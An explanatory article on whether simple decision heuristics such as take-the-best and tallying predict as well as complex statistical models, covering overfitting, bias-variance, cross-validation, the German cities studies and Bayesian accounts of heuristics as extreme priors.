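# Simple heuristics versus complex models, and whether short descriptions generalise better

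## What the dispute is about and the ideas it uses

Forecasters, psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much information a good prediction needs and how complex the model must be. A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores some of the available information by design. Some researchers hold that heuristics can predict new cases at least as well as complex statistical models. Others reply that a complex model does worse only when researchers constrain it poorly. This dispute rests on an older one about Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

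Flu forecasting is one example. Every Friday the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of doctor visits in the previous week that were for flu. Google Flu Trends, which was shut down in 2015, estimated the current week's share from Google searches. Its builders chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and raised the number to about 160 after the system missed the swine flu of 2009. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared the system with the recency heuristic, a one-line rule that predicts this week's share will equal the last one reported. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

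The result is stronger evidence against one large model than for heuristics in general. A regression with two adjustable numbers, using the same CDC figure, did as well as the rule. When the team reran the test on the CDC's original figures, before later corrections, the regression was slightly ahead, at 0.24 against 0.27 for the rule. Google's system also had a separate problem, because people search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill.

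The example raises the questions of whether a rule that ignores information can beat a model that uses all of it, and whether a shorter description makes a model more trustworthy on new cases. The recency heuristic fits into a sentence, while a full statement of Google's model would need to list its variables and their weights. But it isn't obvious that the heuristic's brevity had anything to do with its accuracy. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried the rule "predict the figure from the same week last year", which is just as short and uses just as little information, but its average error was 0.73.

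### Fitting past cases and predicting new ones

Both questions are about generalisation, which is how well a model fitted to some cases predicts others. Fitting a model means adjusting its free numbers, the parameters, until its output is as close as possible to the data. A close fit is a poor guide to prediction, and Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) show why in *The bias bias*, using London's mean temperature on each day of 2000. They fitted polynomials to these temperatures. These are curves that add up powers of the day number (the day, the day squared, the day cubed and so on), each multiplied by a parameter. A polynomial of degree 3 has four parameters, and its curve rises to a summer peak and then falls slightly more sharply. One of degree 12 has thirteen parameters and also follows the ups and downs from month to month.

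Brighton and Gigerenzer drew 50 days at random and fitted polynomials of every degree from 1 to 12 to them, choosing the parameters that minimised the sum of squared errors. They measured the error on those 50 days and on the days they had left out, then averaged the results over 5,000 such samples. On the days used for fitting, error fell as the degree rose. It could not have risen, because a higher-degree polynomial can match any lower-degree one by setting its extra parameters to zero. On the left-out days, the error curve was U-shaped, with its minimum at a low to intermediate degree.

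The rise in error on the right of the U is due to overfitting, which means the curve follows chance features of the sample and so predicts new cases less well. The high error on the left is due to underfitting, which means the curve is too inflexible to follow even the regular pattern.

London's left-out days lie in the same year as the observed ones, so predicting them is a fairly easy test. In *Fast and frugal forecasting*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) set a harder one by fitting polynomials to New York's 2004 temperatures and forecasting those of 2005. A polynomial of degree 25 missed the 2004 temperatures by 4.3°F on average, and one of degree 4 missed them by 5.1°F. But the degree-4 polynomial forecast 2005 better than any other degree they tried. Error doesn't always follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, however. For some very large models, it falls a second time with further growth,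 which researchers call double descent.

Researchers can't score a model on cases that haven't occurred yet, so they set aside some of the cases they already have for testing. In a hold-out test, the simplest method, they fit the model on one part of the data and score it on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k groups, fit the model on all but one, score it on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. The average of the k scores estimates the error on new cases.

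That estimate can mislead, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain at length in *Model validation in machine learning*. If a researcher uses the held-out scores to choose among models, those scores become part of the fitting, and the chosen model's score overstates how well it will predict new cases. The held-out cases must also be new in the respect that matters. If the aim is to predict for new patients, 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases.

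In one comparison of simple and complex methods, the result depended on how they were scored. Nick Chater and colleagues tested several methods on the task of saying which of two German cities was larger. The methods used cues, which are features used for prediction, such as whether a city had a top-flight football team. Take-the-best, a heuristic that decides between two options by the first cue on which they differ, was compared with a neural network and other learning methods. The complex methods did better with large samples. However, Gigerenzer and Brighton recount in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that the scoring had included the cities used for fitting, which favours a model that overfits. When Brighton scored the methods only on unseen cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

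### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine drawing many samples of 50 days and fitting the same kind of curve to each. For any one day, the fitted curves give a spread of predictions. The average squared error of those predictions splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

In full, write f(x) for the true mean temperature on day x, Y for a temperature observed on that day, and g(x) for the prediction of a curve fitted to a random sample. With E for the average over samples and observations, the formula reads:

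E[(Y − g(x))²] = (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + Var(g(x)) + Var(Y)

Bias is the gap between the true mean and the prediction averaged across samples. Variance is the average squared distance of individual predictions from that average, so it measures how much a prediction depends on which days are in the sample. Noise is the scatter of the outcome around its true mean, and no model can remove it.

A method that is wrong on average can still have a smaller error than one that is right on average. Suppose the true mean for a day is 60 degrees. A stiff method, fitted separately to three samples, predicts 56, 57 and 58. Its average prediction is 57, so its squared bias is 9, and its variance is about 0.7. A flexible method fitted to the same samples predicts 54, 60 and 66, so it has no bias but a variance of 24. Leaving aside the noise, which is the same for both, the mean squared error is about 9.7 for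 the stiff method and 24 for the flexible one.

Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same thing in a simulation. Calculating bias requires knowing the true curve, so they invented a location whose temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. They then fitted polynomials of different degrees to samples of 30 noisy observations. Polynomials of degree 1 or 2 are biased because they cannot follow such a curve, while those of degree 3 or higher are unbiased. Degree 3 predicted best, but degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though only degree 10 of the two could match the true curve.

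Reducing either bias or variance tends to increase the other. A forecaster who gives the same answer whatever the data show has zero variance but, barring a lucky guess, a large bias. Allowing every possible curve can eliminate the bias, but it increases the variance. More observations reduce variance, so the best balance between the two depends on the sample size.

In this formula, "bias" is a statistical quantity, unlike the "biases" that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied, which are ways in which human judgement departs from a norm of logic or probability. The exact sum holds only for squared error. Baygin and colleagues note that classification has analogous ideas but no single three-term formula. Much of the research on heuristics scores the share of correct choices between two options, so its bias and variance figures depend on which analogue the researcher adopts.

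### Restraints on fitting

Regularisation is any restraint on fitting that aims to lower variance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes it as trading fit for simplicity. A standard example is ridge regression, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents as accepting some bias to reduce variance. Ordinary regression predicts with a weighted sum of the cues and picks the weights that minimise the squared error. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. When the constant is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as the constant grows, the weights shrink towards zero. Researchers commonly set the constant by cross-validation.

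Bayesian statisticians apply this restraint through a prior, the probability they give each possible model before seeing the data. Someone testing a new drug might give most of the prior probability to "no effect", so that only strong data would shift the conclusion. The ridge penalty has the same effect as a prior that makes small weights more probable than large ones.

Data alone never determine which model to use, because many models fit the same cases equally well but make different predictions about new cases. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these models is its inductive bias. This bias can be a hard limit, such as considering only straight lines. It can also favour some models without ruling any out, which Wilson (2025) calls a soft inductive bias in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

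### Four meanings of "simple"

"Simple" stands for at least four properties in these debates, and a model can have one without the rest.

A method can be simple because it uses few inputs. Across 20 prediction problems that Gigerenzer and Brighton report, take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average to reach a decision, whereas multiple regression used 7.7. Tallying, a heuristic that counts the cues favouring each option and weights them equally, also used 7.7, but it requires less computation than regression because nobody has to estimate any weights.

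The limit on how many data patterns can be fitted is a property of a whole family of models. Suppose each of m cases can be labelled "yes" or "no", which gives 2 to the power m possible labellings. If, for every labelling, the family contains a model that reproduces it, the family can fit any outcome for those cases. Statisticians measure a family's capacity by the largest number of cases for which it can do this. Straight-line boundaries have a low capacity, while the family of all polynomial boundaries has infinite capacity.

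Finally, a model has a short description if it can be written in few bits using a code fixed in advance. The code has to be fixed because, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, changing it can make a short description long or a long one short.

In their example, the family of sine curves y = sin(αx) has one input, one parameter and a short formula, but infinite capacity. With a suitable α, the wave can match any labelling of any number of well-placed points. That α may need a great many digits, so a fitted curve can take long to describe even though the family's formula is short. A fixed table of ten thousand arbitrary answers, by contrast, takes long to write down but cannot adapt to data at all.

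Brighton and Gigerenzer distinguish how much computation a model needs, how flexible it is and how easy it is to explain. They observe that models that need more computation also tend to be more flexible and harder to interpret. This overlap is one reason people switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) sort the many notions of simplicity into two groups. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it could accommodate only a few distinct data patterns, and by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes, mechanisms or variables. Adding a variable to a regression reduces both kinds of parsimony, since the model gains a part and can fit more patterns. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, is parsimonious only by constraints. It has many theoretical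 components, but its predictions are so precise that very few observations would agree with them. Dubova and colleagues count a short description as a form of constraint. This is reasonable for many statistical models, but it would hide the difference between the sine formula and the table of answers.

### The positions

Gerd Gigerenzer and others in the "fast and frugal" programme in psychology hold that when data are scarce and the world is uncertain, a heuristic often predicts better than a complex model because its variance is lower. Bayesian critics answer that discarding information is never the best policy, because a model with a suitable prior can use every cue and do at least as well.

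On the second question, advocates of minimum description length (MDL) choose the model that minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model, and they expect that model to generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation without some assumption about the problem. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues from biology that animals do not learn most of what they do from scratch, and that a genome too small to list the brain's connections has to pass on compact rules for wiring it. Wilson and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin maintain that large neural networks generalise because training favours simple solutions among the many that fit the training data.

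These camps overlap more than the list suggests. Gigerenzer and Peter Grünwald, author of the book *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, both helped write the paper by Dubova and colleagues, which concludes that parsimony is not a universal guide to scientific progress.

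## The case that simple rules can predict better than complex models

The fast-and-frugal programme grew out of Herbert Simon's criticism in the 1950s of theories in which people survey every option, work out the probability and value of each possible outcome, and pick the option with the highest expected value. Simon argued that people lack the time, knowledge and computing power for this. Even in chess, where a best move always exists, nobody can calculate it in a reasonable time. He proposed that people "satisfice" instead, by taking the first option that is good enough. A house seller who satisfices sets a minimum price and accepts the first offer that reaches it.

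Simon called this view bounded rationality and compared it to a pair of scissors, with the mind's limited capacity as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, argued that psychologists had looked only at the mind's limits, and so had dismissed simple rules without testing them fairly. They cite a text by Keeney and Raiffa that called a rule much like take-the-best "naively simple" but reported no test of it.

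Research on linear models in the 1970s had already given a reason to run such tests. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, first with Bernard Corrigan and later alone, compared multiple regression with linear models whose weights were not estimated from data. Some gave every cue the same weight, and others used random weights with the correct sign, so that good school marks counted in a student's favour. These models predicted outcomes such as students' grade averages about as well as regression did. Equal weights are biased, as Collins explains in *Model complexity*, but they depend less on chance features of the sample. The method still needs people to choose relevant cues and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thought they were good at both.

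Dawes dropped the weights but kept all the cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked what would happen if a rule also dropped most of the cues.

### The rules as algorithms

Take-the-best, which chooses between two objects, needs an order of cues. The order comes from their validities. The validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right object and W the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both objects have the same cue value don't count. Among large German cities, a top-flight football team has a validity of 0.87. If one city has a team and the other doesn't, the city with the team is the larger one 87% of the time.

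The rule then has three steps:

1. **Search:** look up both objects on the most valid cue, then on the next most valid, and so on.
2. **Stopping:** stop at the first cue on which the objects differ.
3. **Decision:** choose the object that this cue favours. If no cue separates the objects, guess.

The 1996 version began with an extra step. Someone who had heard of only one of the two cities chose that one without looking up any cues.

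Tallying, which gives every cue one equal vote, requires knowing which way each cue points, but not how valid it is.

Single-cue choice applies the same cue to every pair and guesses when the objects tie on it. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) choose the cue and its direction by trying every combination on the training sample and keeping the most accurate. The most accurate cue need not be the most valid. Being the national capital has a validity of 1 in Germany, because Berlin is the largest city, but it separates only 2% of pairs, so a rule that guessed on the rest would be right about 51% of the time. The football cue separates 30% of pairs and would be right about 61% of the time.

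A fast-and-frugal tree sorts an object into one of two categories by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At each question except the last, one answer classifies the object and the other leads to the next question. At the last question, both answers classify it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a tree for heart-attack patients. The tree classifies a patient as high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 91. Otherwise, it classifies a patient no older than 62 as low risk. For older patients, the risk category depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast.

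The tree classified patients more accurately than some standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. It was simple for a doctor to use, but Leo Breiman and colleagues had built it with a computer-intensive method, and Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that building such a tree can take a lot of computation.

The order of the exits in a tree also affects which errors it makes, as Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) show in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*. A tree with early exits to "high risk" misses fewer seriously ill patients but raises more false alarms, so its designer has to decide which error is worse.

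Take-the-best and tallying can give different answers for the same pair of cities. The table below uses the validities that Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated, but the two cities and their features are invented.

| Cue | Validity | Altburg | Neufeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has hosted a trade exposition | 0.91 | no | no |
| Top-flight football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | no | yes |
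| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

Take-the-best starts with the exposition cue, on which the cities tie. The next cue, football, favours Altburg, so take-the-best chooses Altburg without using the last three rows. Tallying chooses Neufeld by three votes to one. Weighting each vote by its validity gives the same result, by 2.26 points to 0.87.

Take-the-best is noncompensatory, which means that no number of less valid cues can outweigh the first one that separates the objects. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often, among real cities, the less valid cues are right when together they contradict that first cue.

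### The German cities contest

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues. To see how well the rule works with incomplete knowledge, they simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities, and who knew between 0% and 100% of the cue values for the cities they recognised. In a small survey of Chicago students, the cities they recognised were larger than those they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, and the simulation used that figure. There were 500 simulated people for each state of knowledge, and together they made about 858 million choices.

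Colleagues in statistics and economics had suggested the competing methods. Averaged over the levels of knowledge, take-the-best and tallying weighted by validity each chose correctly 65.8% of the time, multiple regression 65.7% and plain tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 cue values per pair on average, while the other three used all 20. Minimalist, a version of take-the-best that tried the cues in random order, still scored 64.7%.

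Two other linear models did worse, at about 62%, because they subtracted points for each feature a city was known to lack. As a result, they sometimes preferred a city the person had never heard of to a familiar one with few features. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models choose the recognised city, as take-the-best does, the whole gap disappeared, so combining many cues had not caused it.

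Regression calculated its weights from the actual populations of all 83 cities, including those it then compared, so the contest did not test generalisation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein intended this as a generous advantage for regression, but it also meant that overfitting could do no harm. The simulation therefore showed that a rule could skip more than two thirds of the information and lose almost no accuracy, but it could not show that skipping information improves accuracy.

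### Predicting cases outside the sample

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the missing test in 1999, on 20 data sets. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The data sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The outcomes included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at age 18 and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. The researchers ran 1,000 hold-out tests on each data set, randomly splitting it into a training half and a test half each time.

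One task was to say which of two American cities had more homeless people per million inhabitants. The most valid of six cues was whether a city had rent control. Los Angeles had it and Chicago did not, so take-the-best correctly chose Los Angeles. New York also had rent control, so the rule wrongly chose it over Chicago. Chicago's rate was 6,618 and New York's was 5,024. Despite such errors, take-the-best predicted new pairs better than multiple regression did, although regression fitted the training half better.

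The same reversal appeared in the average over all 20 data sets. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) gives the accuracies on the test halves. The first column is for cues reduced to yes or no, such as whether a city's unemployment is above the median, and the second is for cues left as numbers.

| Method | Yes-or-no cues | Numerical cues |
|---|---|---|
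| Minimalist | 65% | |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | |

Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression is the programme's best-known result, but it appears only in the first column, where cues such as unemployment were reduced to "high" or "low". This threw away information that regression could have used. With the original numbers, regression gained eight points and take-the-best gained five, which left them tied. Take-the-best used those numbers by choosing the object with the higher or lower value on the first cue that separated the two. The tie is still surprising, because take-the-best ignores most of the cues.

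Naive Bayes, which led in the first column, uses every cue but treats the cues as independent once the outcome is known. That assumption is usually false, so naive Bayes also simplifies, by ignoring the relations between cues. Its two-point lead counts against the idea that stopping at one cue is the best way to simplify, and Bayesian critics have since made this argument.

Regression predicted less accurately than take-the-best on yes-or-no cues because it had to estimate a weight for every cue and account for correlations between cues, often from a few dozen objects or fewer. Take-the-best had to estimate only the order of the cues and the direction of each. Wang and colleagues report that take-the-best's lead over regression was larger in the data sets with fewer objects per cue, as one would expect if variance was the cause.

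Multiple regression is an old method, and a sceptic could say that modern learning algorithms would do better. Brighton's rescoring of the German city task had already suggested otherwise, and Brighton and Gigerenzer later set take-the-best against five such methods on the 83 cities:

- logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the cues into a probability;
- CART, the tree-growing method behind the heart-attack tree;
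- the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the answer of the most similar stored case;
- a neural network with a single layer;
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

Across 5,000 random splits of the cities into training and test sets, take-the-best was more accurate than all five at nearly every sample size. It also beat a "greedy" variant of itself that differed only in how it ordered the cues.

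This test used unseen cities, so it is better evidence than the 1996 contest. But it used only one data set, the one Gigerenzer and Goldstein had first used to demonstrate take-the-best, and the cues were again all yes-or-no. Brighton and Gigerenzer also cite successes for simple rules in dividing money among investments and in spotting lapsed customers. Finding out whether the city result was typical required testing several modern methods on many data sets.

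### Near-parity on 63 data sets

Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects, from fields including medicine, sport, ecology and transport. Some covered a whole population, such as the 29 islands of the Galápagos. In one analysis, each method trained on half the objects and then compared pairs from the other half. Numerical cues kept their original values.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
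|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 |
| CART | 0.746 |
| Take-the-best | 0.743 |
| Single-cue choice | 0.734 |
| Tallying | 0.725 |

The complex methods were more accurate on average. Take-the-best was 0.4 percentage points behind logistic regression, and all five methods were within 2.2 points of one another. With this much data, the simple rules had no general advantage, but they were almost as accurate as the complex methods.

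Single-cue choice did better than tallying, although it used one cue and tallying used them all. The numerical cues may partly explain this. Two objects rarely have the same value on a numerical cue, so the first cue decides almost every pair. Take-the-best then behaves much like a single-cue rule, which would also explain the small gap between the two.

In a second analysis, Şimşek and Buckmann gave each method one comparison at a time. No object appeared in more than one comparison, so each comparison was independent evidence. The ranking changed, and after very few comparisons tallying was generally the most accurate method by a substantial margin. It fell behind only as the sample grew and the other methods could learn which cues were more reliable.

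Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig had found a somewhat different result with 19 of Czerlinski's 20 data sets, training the methods on samples of two to ten objects. Tallying was narrowly the best with two objects, but take-the-best with numerical cues was best with three to ten. With seven objects it was right 74% of the time, close to the 76% it reached after training on half the data. Even with numerical cues, regression did not overtake tallying until the sample reached nine objects.

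In both studies, heuristics have the advantage in tiny samples, but the best heuristic differs. Şimşek and Buckmann point out that the earlier study gave tallying only yes-or-no cues, while take-the-best could use numerical values. Regression had a similar handicap in 1999.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Tallying only has to learn each cue's direction. Şimşek and Buckmann worked out how many examples this takes. Suppose a cue used in the right direction gives the correct answer with probability p, where p is above one half. The learner takes n independent pairs of objects that differ on both the cue and the outcome, and adopts whichever direction was right more often, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

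The number of pairs that favour the true direction follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Let e₁ be the probability of ending up with the right direction. The probability of then judging a new pair correctly is

e₂ = p·e₁ + (1 − p)(1 − e₁)

The first term covers a learner who has the cue's direction right, and the second covers one who has it backwards and so succeeds only when the cue is wrong.

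For a cue with p = 0.8, the learner has the right direction with probability 0.8 after one example, and e₂ is 0.68. After three examples, the learner has the wrong direction only if at least two were misleading, so the probability of the right direction rises to 0.90 and e₂ rises to 0.74. After five examples, e₂ is 0.77; it cannot exceed 0.80. A second or fourth example adds nothing on average, because it can only confirm the current majority or produce a tie.

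For any cue, a single example is enough to reach at least 83% of the accuracy the cue can give. Highly valid cues are learned fastest because they rarely mislead. A weak cue is hard to learn, but using it backwards does little damage, since a cue that is right 55% of the time would still be right 45% of the time.

The calculation counts only informative pairs, which can be scarce. The football cue separates fewer than a third of pairs of German cities, so a learner would have to see three or four pairs to get one useful example. Using real data, Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig found that the estimated direction of a cue was right about 60% of the time with two objects, more than 70% with six and 80% with ten.

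They also found that the directions of the cues mattered more than their order. In samples of two objects, take-the-best's accuracy correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with the number of directions it had right. The correlation between its accuracy and how well it had ordered the cues was at most 0.2 at every sample size. Order still makes some difference, because Minimalist, which searches the cues in random order, did worse than take-the-best.

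These results bear on the common criticism that take-the-best is simple only because somebody has already done the hard work of ordering the cues. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated that ordering nine cues for the 83 cities takes 30,627 comparisons, one for each cue in each pair of cities. Finding the exact order in the full set of cities would take that many. But the rule works nearly as well with a rough order based on a handful of cities, so a person who uses it needs to make only a small fraction of those comparisons.

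People may not even need a sample. Katsikopoulos and his co-authors asked participants which way they thought the cues in ten data sets pointed, and gave take-the-best those directions. In most of the ten, the rule did as well as one would expect if it had learned the order of the cues from half the objects. This fits Dawes's view of what people are good at. It also means that the rule's success in such cases comes partly from people's prior knowledge, which a complex model could use too.

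### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it, so no rule is good or bad in itself. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) presents this as a return to Simon's two blades. He says he introduced the term "ecological rationality" because some economists had come to use "bounded rationality" to mean finding the best option under constraints, and some psychologists used it to mean irrationality.

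On this view, a way of deciding is good if it works well in the world, whether or not its choices are consistent with one another. Gigerenzer accepts expected utility maximisation for "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible outcome and its consequences. He notes that Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for the theory, limited it in the same way. He objects to using it as a universal standard that also covers situations where unforeseen things can happen or where nobody can compute the best choice. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer's latest account, *Fast-and-frugal heuristics* (2025), again describes conditions under which heuristics do well and conditions under which they don't.

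Such a claim would be empty if researchers judged the fit only by whether the rule succeeded. They need conditions they can check beforehand, and take-the-best has several. One is that the environment is noncompensatory, like the rule, which means that each cue's weight in a linear model is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. Suppose that the five cues in the table of invented cities had the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Altburg would score 8 for its football team, and Neufeld 7 for its three features together. The linear model would choose Altburg, as take-the-best did, and the two methods would agree on every other pair as well. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues found such weights in 4 of the 20 data sets.

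The two methods agree much more often than that figure suggests, because they can also agree on individual pairs of objects. If one object is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on one, any sensible rule will choose it. A weaker condition is enough for linear models that rank the cues in the same order as take-the-best. If we add up each object's cue values in that order, starting with the top cue, and one object's running total is never behind and is ahead at least once, both methods will choose that object.

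Şimşek checked 51 real data sets in 2013 for these three conditions. As Wang and colleagues report, at least one of them held for 90% of pairs in the median data set, and for 97% when the cues were yes-or-no. This helps to explain why the contests were so close, because on most pairs take-the-best and a linear model with the same cue order must choose the same object. However, it supports only the claim that ignoring cues seldom reduces accuracy. Neither method can be more accurate on those pairs, so any advantage for the heuristic has to come from estimating its cue order and directions more reliably than the linear model estimates its weights.

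Tallying can be more accurate than take-the-best when there are many cues, since later cues can correct the mistakes of the first. In the extreme case, where the cues include every possible cue that is right more often than not but not always, tallying makes no errors. When there are very few cues relative to the number of objects, take-the-best is more accurate in most possible environments with fewer than 1,000 objects, as Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage found by counting them. These results are about possible environments and don't show how often people meet each kind.

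People are ecologically rational only if they pick the right rule for the task. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested whether they do by asking participants to act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. Participants got no feedback on the first 24 pairs, but after that they were told whether they were right. For one group, take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time, and for the other a weighted sum did. The first group's choices came to match take-the-best more often, and the second group's less often.

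Participants in that experiment got plenty of feedback on a single repeated task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how people choose a rule without such feedback, and suspect that people mostly learn this from one another. They also say that researchers understand less about when fast-and-frugal trees work than about when take-the-best does.

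## The case that ignoring information is never best

In most of these contests, the heuristics were mainly compared with a regression that had no safeguard against overfitting. Clare Harries and Mandeep Dhami objected to this in a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's summary of the programme. Analysts normally drop cues whose weights could easily be due to chance, but the regressions in the contests kept every cue. Harries and Dhami thought it would be fairer to use regressions that dropped the weak ones. Others have since argued more generally that ignoring information is only a crude way to limit overfitting, and that a method that limits it better can use every cue and predict at least as well.

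### Other learners on the German cities

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, set take-the-best against four methods that psychologists and computer scientists already used for other tasks. They described each pair of German cities by nine numbers, one per cue. The number was 1 if only the first city had the feature, −1 if only the second had it, and 0 if they tied. Taking each pair in both orders gave 6,806 comparisons. The four methods were:

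- the nearest-neighbour method;
- the Generalized Context Model, which takes a vote among all stored pairs and gives the most similar ones the most weight;
- a small neural network, with two units between its nine inputs and its output;
- C4.5, a program that grows decision trees.

Each method learned from a share of the 6,806 comparisons and then answered all of them, including those it had learned from. Brighton later corrected this way of scoring. Take-the-best was the most accurate method when the share was small, and almost as accurate as the others when it was large.

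These results hardly count against take-the-best. But Chater and colleagues also mention simulations of the same task by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin. In these, ridge regression, which uses all the cues, beat take-the-best when data were scarce, which is when heuristics are supposed to have the advantage.

Chater and colleagues also found overfitting in their own work. The Generalized Context Model became slightly more accurate when they let it weight the nine cues differently and tuned the weights on all the comparisons. The gain disappeared when they tuned the weights on some comparisons and tested the model on the rest.

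Gigerenzer and Goldstein had presented the 1996 contest as proof that a method can succeed in the real world without satisfying the classical norms of rational inference. Chater and colleagues' main reply was that multiple regression is not such a norm. The laws of probability are meant to hold for every problem, whereas regression assumes that the effects of the cues add up, which is true only of some problems. Outperforming regression therefore does not show that a rule can outperform inference based on probability theory.

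They also distinguished rational calculation from rational description. A bird's wing is close to the shape an engineer would calculate as best, which helps explain why the bird can fly, although the bird calculates nothing. Probability theory can likewise explain why a rule succeeds, even if the people who use the rule never work out a probability. Programme members had used ordinary mathematics to work out when take-the-best succeeds. This answers the claim that heuristics make rational norms unnecessary, but it leaves open what a rational method would do with the cues that take-the-best ignores.

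### Tallying as an extreme prior

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argued that tallying and take-the-best are what Bayesian models become when their priors are infinitely strong. They also argued that a weaker prior predicts better.

Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights

ŵ = argmin { ‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖² }

X is a table with one row of cue values (1, 0 or −1) for each training comparison. y lists the outcomes (1 or −1), and w lists the weights. The double bars with the exponent stand for a sum of squares, and θ sets the size of the penalty in the second term.

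The matching prior for each weight is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero. If the curve has standard deviation η and the noise has variance σ², then θ = σ²/η². A narrow curve therefore means a strong prior and a heavy penalty.

Making this penalty ever heavier doesn't produce tallying, because the weights all shrink towards zero but remain unequal. Cues that did better in training keep larger weights. Parpart and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the learner already knows which way each cue points. This removes half of each bell curve and leaves only weights with the right sign, so they call the result the half-ridge model.

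To see what happens as the prior gets stronger, take the distribution of the weights after the data have come in, before cutting off the half with the wrong signs. It is Gaussian, with

mean = (XᵀX + (σ²/η²)I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

covariance = σ²(XᵀX + (σ²/η²)I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. When η is very small, σ²/η² is so large that XᵀX hardly matters. The mean is then close to (η²/σ²)Xᵀy, and each weight has a standard deviation close to η.
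2. The mean shrinks in proportion to η², and the standard deviation only in proportion to η. If we divide all the weights by η, the centre of the distribution moves to zero while its spread stays at 1.
3. Restoring the known signs leaves half of the same standard bell curve for every cue. The average of such a half-curve is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so every rescaled weight ends up at +0.80 or −0.80.

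Dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change which object gets the higher total, so the model makes the same choices as tallying, which simply counts the cues. The training data no longer have any influence.

A small example shows how gradual the change is. Suppose two uncorrelated cues each separate the objects in ten training comparisons, and one is right nine times and the other six. Ordinary regression would give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With σ² set to 1, the half-ridge model gives these weights:

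| Width of the prior (η) | Cue right 9 times in 10 | Cue right 6 times in 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.81 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0083 | 0.0080 | 1.03 |

The better cue keeps some advantage however strong the prior is, and loses it only in the limit. This limit doesn't require the prior to be a bell curve. Parpart and colleagues found that the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, also turns into tallying when the cue directions are known.

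### Take-the-best as a limit

Take-the-best needed a different model because it measures the validity of each cue separately and so ignores overlap between cues. Ordinary regression accounts for overlap by dividing the weight between cues that carry the same information. Parpart and colleagues therefore built a model whose prior controls how strongly it accounts for overlap.

The model predicts the same outcome several times, once for each cue. Each prediction has a direct weight for its own cue and cross-weights for all the others, and the prior penalises only the cross-weights. With no penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. An infinite penalty sets the cross-weights to zero, so each prediction depends only on its own cue, whose weight is 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. The model then follows whichever prediction is largest in absolute size.

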